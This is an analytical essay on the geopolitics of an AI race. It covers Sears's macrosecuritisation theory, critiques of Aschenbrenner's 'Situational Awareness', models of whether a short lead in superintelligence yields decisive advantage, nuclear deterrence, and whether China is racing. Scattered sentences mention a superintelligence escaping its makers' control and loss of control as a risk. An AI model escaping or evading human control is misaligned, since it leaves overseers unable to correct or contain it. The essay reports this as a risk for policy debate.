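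In his doctoral dissertation, Sears asked why states so often fail to act against such threats. According to the abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. There is no world government to speak for humanity, so the great powers decide together whether to treat something as a common threat. In each case Sears found two competing accounts of the danger. In one, the technology threatens everybody, and states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival state is the threat, and the nation needs the technology to survive.

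He identified three conditions that decide between them: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government and what they want, and what political leaders believe about the danger. The national account wins when these conditions make "fear of 'the Other'" stronger than fear of the common threat.

States did not always put the national account first. Futerman lists ten cases that Sears considered, including climate change and biodiversity loss, and counts four as at least partial successes for the common approach: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. In the failed case closest to AI, many scientists and some politicians wanted international control of atomic energy after 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union each came to fear losing an arms race more than it feared the bomb.

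These cases show that the two accounts of a danger compete, and that fear of a rival often defeats cooperation. They are weaker evidence that describing a danger in national terms causes cooperation to fail. Sears defined "macrosecuritisation failure", his term for the failure to secure humanity, partly as states not doing enough to reduce the danger, so its link to a bad outcome is true by definition. Futerman conceded to a reader that the definition is slippery. The cases also differ in more than language, because a country could win a war with an atomic bomb but not by damaging the ozone layer. Military usefulness may explain both why states described a danger in national terms and why they failed to cooperate.

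Scholars disagree on what counts as success. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that none of the many attempts to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has succeeded, and that existing explanations of the failures are piecemeal. Securing humanity also carries risks, since somebody has to decide what humanity needs. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, starts from Sears's work and asks in the subtitle whether the idea safeguards humanity or globalises power. A government could abuse emergency powers claimed in the name of humanity just as easily as those claimed in the name of the nation.

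### Futerman's case against the essay

Futerman argues that *Situational Awareness* repeats the pattern Sears found in the failures. He counts 31 mentions of national security and six of humanity. Aschenbrenner uses the word "existential" seven times, three times about the race with China and only once clearly about AI's danger to humanity. These counts are weak evidence, since an essay about rivalry will naturally mention nations. But Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of an automated researcher, which does show that he sees the main danger in the rivalry.

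Futerman's more important claim is that the essay helps create the situation it describes. The government project Aschenbrenner predicts would be so expensive and unusual that officials would launch it only if they thought the nation's survival depended on it. A writer who persuades them of this makes the project more likely. China would then have more reason to start its own, and each country's project would confirm the other's fears. Once both believe survival depends on being first, neither will trust the other enough to build the technology together or to refrain from building it.

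He also doubts that the United States could use its lead to improve safety. A security establishment can keep racing when nobody else is. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. People who won support by saying that America had to be first would also later have to persuade the same audience to slow down. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on that audience changing its mind within months.

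Futerman finds the case against a pause circular. Aschenbrenner says that America cannot pause because it must lead, then presents his own position as the sensible alternative to an unworkable pause. Futerman thinks a pause might be easier than Aschenbrenner assumes. If AGI costs ten or a hundred times more than expected, only a government could afford it, and a pause would spare governments an enormous expense they might not have wanted. This argument holds only if the cost is that high. Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year for the large technology companies by 2025 or 2026, which would let them pay for much of the work themselves.

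Futerman's best historical argument concerns the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the Americans gave up theirs. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so both sides could renounce it without either disarming first. Formulating and negotiating the plan took only about a year, which partly answers the objection that there is no time. But inspectors would still have to detect a secret project, and Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating applies to an early agreement as well as a late one.

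Kunadu accepts that governments will treat AI as a matter of security, but he thinks they should concentrate on the unrestricted release of dangerous models, very rapid increases in capability, and the use of AI in weapons. He gives an example from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download. Commentators worried that the model was Chinese, but he thinks they should have worried more about the precedent of unrestricted release. At about the same time, OpenAI's o3-mini became the first model to reach "medium" on the company's own scale of risk from autonomous behaviour, and this attracted much less attention. People who see only a contest between countries can easily overlook such a warning about an American model.

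### How the bomb became permanent

Matthew Rendall built on Sears's work in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), published in the European Journal of International Relations. He wanted to know why countries built nuclear weapons and why they still have them. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he gives two reasons.

People disagreed at the start about the danger of nuclear weapons. Leading scientists called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the threat, armies and alliances depended on the weapons. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and hard to remove by the time they do.

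The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer while making them far more destructive when they come. The people alive now get most of the benefit, and later generations carry most of the risk. Kunadu offers a simple calculation that fits here. If the chance of catastrophe is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is:

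1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1% annual risk comes to about 63% over a century. For a president who serves eight years it is less than 8%, and the next president faces the same odds and the same temptation to leave the problem alone. Rendall does not think voters make this calculation deliberately. Surveys have found that many Americans and Russians believe a nuclear war could well kill them, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 Howard Schuman and his colleagues reported that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and one they could do nothing about.

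Rendall cautiously extends this to AI. He thinks work on the alignment problem might drag on for a long time, or that a solution might not last, though many people expect the danger from superintelligence to end once somebody solves the problem. If he is right, each new model would carry a risk that looked small beside the profit. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Companies climb a ladder in the dark and earn five times as much at each rung, but the top rung explodes, and nobody knows which one it is.

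This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, because by then an army and an economy would depend on the technology. But it also weakens Futerman's hope that things would go better if people talked about humanity instead of nations. According to Rendall, an uncertain danger that lies mostly in the future is easy to neglect even without a foreign rival. Judging by the survey Karnofsky cited, specialists also disagree about AI at least as much as politicians disagreed about the bomb in 1945.

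### What the race argument's defenders can reply

Aschenbrenner answers the charge that he is creating a rivalry by writing in *The Project* that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". Putin and the Chinese government had declared their ambitions years before the essay appeared, and American export controls were already in place. Sears had already chosen AI as a case of great-power rivalry, and Futerman himself accepts that governments had long treated it as a route to national supremacy. If the contest exists anyway, safety researchers who refuse to discuss it leave the subject to people who care less about loss of control. An official who has read Aschenbrenner at least knows that a superintelligence might escape its makers' control.

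He can also say that Futerman draws the line between nation and humanity in the wrong place. A permanent world dictatorship would harm everybody, beginning with the Chinese, and leave their descendants no chance to correct its mistakes. Someone who tries to prevent it is defending humanity, even if they do so through an American victory. Futerman has no good answer to this, saying only that universal causes, such as the defence of the free world in the Cold War, tend in practice to look like national ones. But the danger of lock-in does not show that racing is the best way to prevent it, especially since an American government could abuse the same power.

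The most practical reply is that governments act on national interests. In Sears's own theory, the great powers decide, and they are unlikely to accept limits that weaken them. Futerman counts nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success for the common approach, but it is also Aschenbrenner's favourite example. He says it worked because the United States offered peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for restraint and backed the bargain with military power. Both descriptions may be true, in which case an appeal to humanity succeeds when powerful states also gain from it.

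That still leaves open what the national interest is. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is not in the self-interest of powerful nations, because it would make catastrophe more likely, including through nuclear instability, and the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. An American official who cares only about Americans has reason to fear losing control of AI, since that would kill or disempower Americans too.

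### Did the essay describe the race or help to cause it?

It could have done both, and Aschenbrenner's own history of the bomb shows how hard the two are to separate. Leo Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, which led to a committee and very little money. The full programme began in December 1941, after a British report had concluded that a bomb was possible and American officials had ignored the report for months. Szilard's letter probably brought the project forward, but the physics and the war were also major reasons the government pursued it.

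For AI, the order of events would help show whether the essay affected policy. If officials had drafted a policy before June 2024, the essay did not cause it. If they adopted one of Aschenbrenner's more distinctive proposals soon afterwards and credited him in memos or testimony, the essay probably had some effect. General talk of beating China would show much less, because many other people were saying the same thing. On the Chinese side, the strongest evidence of influence would be internal documents that cite American talk of a race as a reason to spend more or to reject cooperation.

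Looking back in 2026, Dubach found Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where export controls had become looser than Aschenbrenner expected. That failed forecast counts against his claim that the government's response was inevitable. It also counts against the strongest version of Futerman's charge, since the essay did not bring about the security measures it called for. The essay could still have made officials more afraid of China without making them more careful about the laboratories.

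The missile gap suggests a further test. If officials are responding to a real contest, good evidence that China is further behind than they thought, or is not trying to build superintelligence at all, should make them more willing to slow down. If they kept the same urgency and found new reasons for it, Futerman would have the better explanation.

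## Would reaching superintelligence first give a country a decisive advantage?

How much risk a country should run in a race to superintelligence depends on what the winner gets. Coming second would be a disaster if the first country could dominate every rival, but unpleasant and survivable if the second country arrived a few months later and its nuclear weapons still worked.

Several steps also separate owning the best AI model from dominating a rival. The model has to speed up research, and the research has to produce new weapons or faster economic growth. Factories and armies have to turn the results into deployed forces, which then have to prevail against a country whose nuclear weapons can destroy cities.

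### A lead in what?

Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that people who warn of a Chinese lead in AI seldom explain what China would be ahead in. He was answering Amodei, who had written that Chinese projects with such a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Different countries might lead in test scores, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics and manufacturing. For example, the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

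Before calling a lead dangerous, Bauschard would ask whether it helps with attack or defence, works reliably outside benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), is big enough to beat the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and will outlast the next model release. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that a better model does not produce drones by itself. People still have to find the minerals, make the components, build the factories and train the units that will fly the drones.

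Daniel Remler, whose report on Chinese models appears in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), goes further and wants policymakers to stop thinking about relative position at all. A Chinese system that can help with a serious cyberattack is dangerous even if an American system is better.

Aschenbrenner does answer Bauschard's main question. He thinks the lead that matters is in automating AI research, and he expects everything else to follow from it. This claim is specific enough to work through with numbers.

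### A six-month lead, worked through

Suppose country A automates its research at month 0, and from then on its science and engineering run ten times faster than before. Country B does the same at month 6, starting from the same knowledge A had at month 0. This ignores the half-year of ordinary progress B makes in the meantime. By month 6, A has done five years' worth of ordinary research. If A discovers the design for a new weapon at that point, B will discover it at month 12.

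Suppose both countries need three years to build the factories, mass-produce the weapon and train people to use it. A has it in service at month 42 and B at month 48. A has the weapon to itself for only six months, even though it gained five years in the laboratory.

Three years is not a pessimistic guess for heavy industry. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Superintelligent engineers with robots might be much quicker. But if they cut the three years to three months in both countries, B is still only six months behind, although it has far less warning. The order changes only if one country builds faster than the other:

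| Time needed to build and field the weapon | A has it | B has it | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years in both countries | Month 42 | Month 48 | A, by 6 months |
| One year in A, three in B | Month 18 | Month 48 | A, by 30 months |
| Three years in A, one in B | Month 42 | Month 24 | B, by 18 months |

In the last row, A invents everything first but fields it second. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND. He suggests that the most important military benefits of AGI may go to whoever uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. That requires getting large numbers of people with conflicting interests to change what they do, and he doubts that the obstacle is a lack of intelligence.

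A's position may also be stronger than a six-month lead suggests. As long as both countries keep inventing at ten times the old speed, B's newest equipment will be behind A's by what used to be five years of progress. When B fields its first new weapon at month 48, A is fielding something it invented at month 12, after ten years' worth of research. But a five-year gap in equipment is not unusual between great powers, and it rarely settles a war by itself.

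A would therefore need something more. It could use the weapon at once, but it would have to win within six months. If its factories produce the planned stock evenly over two years, it will have only a quarter of that stock when B's first weapons arrive. A could also sabotage B or cut off its chips to stop it from catching up, but B might treat either as an act of war. Or A's lead could grow because being ahead speeds up its progress.

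Software weapons don't need a factory, so if A discovers a way to break into B's military networks at month 6, it can use it that week, while B gets an equally good defender only at month 12. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks cyberwar is the field where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but he doubts that it would leave an enemy defenceless. There is no reliable way to break into an air-gapped computer, which has no connection to an outside network, and cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try.

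Fearon is a little more worried. An AI that could remove every intruder from one country's systems while disabling its enemy's communications might make that country's conventional forces much stronger, at least for a while. But if both sides had such tools, neither could be sure that its own equipment would work in a war, which might make both more reluctant to start one.

### Copying and theft

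The example assumes that B has to discover everything for itself. If B can get A's results after two months, A's lead shrinks from five years of progress to 20 months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists espionage, which might make any advantage short-lived, among the reasons some analysts are less afraid of a decisive lead.

A rival can sometimes copy an AI advance without spies. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought writes in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also collect its answers and train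 their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. CNAS describes Chinese campaigns of "adversarial distillation", in which developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their abilities. The design of a physical product is even harder to keep secret, since a rival can buy one robot or chip and take it apart.

Some people expect all this to get harder once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, pointed out that there would then be no human researchers to bribe and no way to plant a human spy. Stopping AI systems from leaking should be easier than stopping an industry of people, and a country further into an intelligence explosion should be harder to hack. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow every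 other country if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

It seems plausible that reaching superintelligence first would give a decisive advantage to a laboratory that keeps its discoveries secret, provided that its AI systems follow instructions. This is much less plausible for a country that wants to make money from the discoveries, because customers abroad would use the new AI, foreign factories would build the new machines, and foreigners would learn something from each sale. A country that hides its results keeps its lead but gives up much of the wealth that might have made the lead decisive.

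### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. It could not under ordinary exponential growth. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

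AGI might change this by closing a loop much like Karnofsky's, with output going into more computers and robots, so that a bigger economy grows faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Take two countries with starting sizes of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.01, so that they begin by growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one. After 40 years it is six times the size, and after 49 years about 51 times. (The formula breaks down in year 50, when it gives infinite output.)

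An EA Forum post on poor countries and AI, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, compares the effect to cyclists in the Tour de France. The distance between riders a fixed number of seconds apart grows when the road turns downhill, even if they pedal equally hard.

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. He also considers several objections to his own argument, the simplest being that countries trade. If everyone else forms one large market, that market is the bigger economy and grows faster than the leader, so the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could take it past half, since Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying America's present ratio to everyone else, 25 to 75, by eight gives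 a share of a little over 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country is self-sufficient. To make advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would first have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography. Davidson thinks the leading country might still accept the loss of trade. If a complete break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half. It would also recover soon if economies were doubling every year or faster.

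He finds the spread of technology a much more serious problem. Copying technology is usually easier than inventing it, which is partly how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century. AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. An American company earns a fee, but the robots, and the next generation that they build, are in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and Chinese competitors might take their customers.

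Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls against authoritarian countries. He calls his conclusions tentative and is unsure whether the spread of technology would prevent even this bloc from succeeding.

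A coalition could also split after it pulls ahead. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to form the coalition. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold them together, and a single country has a government to prevent such a split.

The value of a head start depends less on its length than on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson guesses that soon after AGI, the stock of factories, robots and other physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, a six-month head start would leave a country with about 1.4 times as much capital as it would otherwise have had. If the stock doubled every month, the same head start would leave it with 64 times as much. He later added that he now found very fast doubling more plausible, because AI might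 have improved itself enormously before the factories started to multiply.

A temporary economic lead could also become permanent in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would stay ahead even after other countries had the same technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the solar system.

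Sytsma studies the same problem with a model of two rival blocs. He tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. Each gap tends to fade as the follower copies and invests. But using AI widely also teaches a country how to improve it, and countries use better AI more widely. In the simplest case, where both have plenty of hardware, the gaps grow by themselves if

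β × ρ > a × b

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use, and a and b are the yearly rates at which the quality gap and the usage gap would otherwise fade. If both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the condition holds when β and ρ are each slightly above 0.2. An early lead can therefore become overwhelming without an intelligence explosion.

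Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start left the leader with 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 46% of the runs. A head start eight times as long, 24 months, raised that only to 62%, which suggests that the feedback between the gaps matters more than the size of the initial lead.

The percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose to test, so they are not forecasts. He drew β and ρ evenly from between 0 and 1 because there is no evidence about what they should be. About five in six such pairs pass the 0.04 threshold, which is why the model mostly produces runaway leads. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

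He found that a follower has a much better chance of catching up if it acts while the gap is small. Even in his worst cases, dominance takes up to two decades to develop, and the rival will probably act in that time. The outcome may also be undramatic. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) begins its list of outcomes with one in which bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt calmly.

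### What won the Gulf War?

Aschenbrenner's main example of the effect of a technological lead in battle is the defeat of Iraq in 1991. Technology mattered, but the coalition had other advantages. It spent five months assembling its forces in Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did not attack them. The coalition then bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before starting the ground offensive.

The Iraqi army also fought badly. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in a 1996 article in the journal *International Security* that it took both advanced technology and Iraqi incompetence to produce such a one-sided result. Iraq's Republican Guard had piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The sand could not stop a modern tank round, and it showed the Americans where to aim. American Marines with tanks from the 1960s suffered losses about as light as those of army units with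 the newest equipment. In computer re-creations of one tank battle, American losses rose steeply when analysts removed either the Iraqi mistakes or the most advanced American weapons.

If Biddle is right, a lead in technology is most valuable against an opponent who makes mistakes, and a competent opponent can avoid much of the damage. Weisiger draws a similar lesson from the 2003 Iraq War. An army unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite one, but AGI would bring smaller gains against an advanced army that lacked only AGI. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so a military built around AI would need a constant supply of replacements, which makes manufacturing important again.

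An AGI might find the best available military strategy, but that strategy would still be a gamble. Weisiger points to Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because an army has to cross open ground to take territory.

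In 1991 the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. When the United States did remove him, it could not establish the kind of government it wanted, and Weisiger notes that this was not for lack of military strength. A country that won the race to superintelligence and wanted to dominate China would face the same problem with a much larger population and a nuclear-armed government.

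### Could the leader disarm a nuclear power?

In his chapter in the RAND collection, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", Fearon argues that nuclear weapons removed the usual need to defeat an enemy's army before destroying its cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still cannot make North Korea give up its own.

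Fearon compares old-fashioned war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run. A government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk. Economic growth or better drones do not change that, so even an enormous lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

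The leading country could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, or by building an almost perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment it had never tested together.

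A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 200 only 13% of the time, and on average two survive. With a 99.9% chance for each, it succeeds 82% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a flaw in the plan might leave dozens of weapons intact and a successful attack on the command network might stop them all. But the attacker cannot find out beforehand whether its real chance is 99% or 99.9%, and it could lose several cities if it is wrong.

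The rival can also make the problem harder, often with technology that already exists. It can add decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If better sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, where American anti-submarine forces could not reach them. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

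A perfect defence would be similarly hard to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can multiply the objects the defender has to track. Even if no missile got through, a desperate government could smuggle bombs into the other country. Smugglers move large amounts of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia before using them to attack airfields.

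The opposing case is that advanced AI might locate and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by being hard to find, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that several analysts, including Aschenbrenner, hold this view. Finding the submarines and launchers would require combining faint signals from very many sensors into one reliable picture. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon relies on, argues that no computer may be able to do this well enough, because the calculation grows too fast and the defender can keep adding decoys.

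Other writers think it is a mistake to list particular weapons, because a superintelligence might find something that nobody has thought of. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes seriously the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system, and cites a comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs. However, the Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies and were helped by a smallpox epidemic. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

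Fearon replies that policy cannot be discussed if people may imagine an AI with any ability that physics allows. They can then imagine it overcoming every defence, eventually by brainwashing the enemy's leaders. He adds that racing for such powers would not make sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with them. He therefore starts from what even a superintelligence could not do, such as foresee the result of a private coin toss that decides where a general attacks, or calculate the course of a war from information it does not have. Rendall and colleagues object that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are writing about superintelligence in general, but the objection applies to weapons too.

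Fearon's argument is more convincing on conquest, at least for a lead of months. A country that races for an unknown weapon is betting that the weapon exists, that the leader will find it first, and that the rival's simplest precautions won't work. His argument is weaker for a short period after a breakthrough, because a government has to notice the danger before it starts on decoys and new submarine bases, and both take time to build. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that rushing to restore deterrence would also be dangerous. A software attack would leave the least time to prepare. But he points out that disabling command systems works only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

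A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds that the race argument has a problem whether or not nuclear deterrence survives AGI. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if it is undermined, the danger to international security is grave whoever wins.

### Could a rival decline without being conquered?

Nuclear weapons protect a government from invasion, but they cannot keep its economy from falling behind. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. A country that led in AI might therefore reduce China to a minor power without disarming it, which is close to what Amodei hoped his coalition would do.

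IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power entirely or if the country is no longer a great power. This falls far short of the complete world domination Bostrom describes, and a leading country could achieve it even if all of China's missiles remained in their silos.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), divides the sources of power in this wider sense into military force and deterrence, the resources that support national power, and a state's ability to understand and adapt to events. A country could gain in one of these while losing in another. For example, it might have the best weapons but respond badly to mass unemployment. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes uses a similarly broad idea of power. He examines how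 either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges, so he does not assume that all the benefit goes to whichever country gets there first. CNAS introduced the report by remarking that AGI's effect on this rivalry had received comparatively little rigorous study, despite all the attention to AGI itself.

Decline of this kind is the more believable route to dominance, but it needs a different kind of lead from the one in the race argument. Six months would not be enough unless factories could multiply within weeks. The leader would have to stay ahead for years, stop its technology from spreading and keep its allies united while they gave up profitable trade. China would still have its nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them if its leaders thought the government was about to fall.

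## Is China racing for the same prize?

Aschenbrenner's case for a race depended on a serious rival, and in 2024 he admitted that China was not yet much of one. He expected its leaders to recognise the importance of AGI and then compete with everything the state could mobilise. More than two years later, Chinese leaders talk mostly about using AI across the economy. The heads of several Chinese AI companies talk about AGI, and lately about AI that improves itself. Neither group has nearly as much compute as its American counterparts. People who argue about whether "China" is racing often use evidence about the leaders' aims, the companies' aims or their compute to settle a question about one of the others.

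### An American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 about the danger of talking about AI as a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

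He accepts that the two countries compete, but rejects the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he separates two motives. Some people want their country to reach AGI first because they expect superintelligence and a durable advantage over every other nation. Others think this is fantasy, but still want their country to stay ahead in a strategically important "normal" technology. Both groups may support some of the same policies, so a government's funding of chip factories does not show which motive it has.

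He finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he worries that governments may disagree about the stakes, and he asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if leaders had had vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a related paper, contains much of the evidence that the story began in America. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition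 would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win "the AI War".

These people stood to gain from the story, but their warnings could still be true. Zuckerberg was also talking about ordinary competition, which Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore depends on what the Chinese have been doing. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *Against Racing to AGI*, from the same year, also concludes that no race to AGI was yet under way.

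### What Chinese leaders say and fund

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) presents the Chinese evidence as an imaginary debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doubts it.

The Believer and the Skeptic disagree partly about translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, or it can mean "general-purpose AI", in contrast to a program that only recognises faces. The Believer points out that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Skeptic replies that party newspapers usually explain such announcements afterwards. A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily* explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks, and said it was still at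 an early stage.

Lower-level officials seem to have read it the same way. When the industry ministry offered funding for "AGI", it listed the subject alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described would have data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The Believer has a better argument about money. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in support for AI over five years, and its chairman called large models a pillar of national security. That is $28 billion a year, while Stargate, the American data-centre project for OpenAI, was meant to spend $100 billion a year. The Chinese money was also supposed to cover robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and much else, and the Skeptic doubts that cautious state banks would risk it on AGI. But the chairman named computing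 centres as a priority, so some of the money would probably go to the infrastructure that an AGI project needs.

Public statements are harder to weigh. Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy, and a government that was racing would have reason to say something similar. The Skeptic has better evidence in the delayed launch of Baidu's chatbot. Baidu had a demonstration version in March 2023, but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and give it a licence before it could open the service to the public.

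ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI within a few years, and no central effort to build it.

Later plans fit that verdict. The most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI policy is the AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the country's industries, as the Internet+ plan of 2015 tried to do with the internet. According to Transformer, the initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems, and it contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes general AI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

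The omission of superintelligence from the published plan is limited evidence, since a secret weapons programme would be left out too. But Chinese ministries and provinces use such documents to set their own priorities, as the industry ministry did in its funding round. If Beijing wanted the whole country to work towards superintelligence, it would be odd to tell local officials to put AI into healthcare and traffic management instead.

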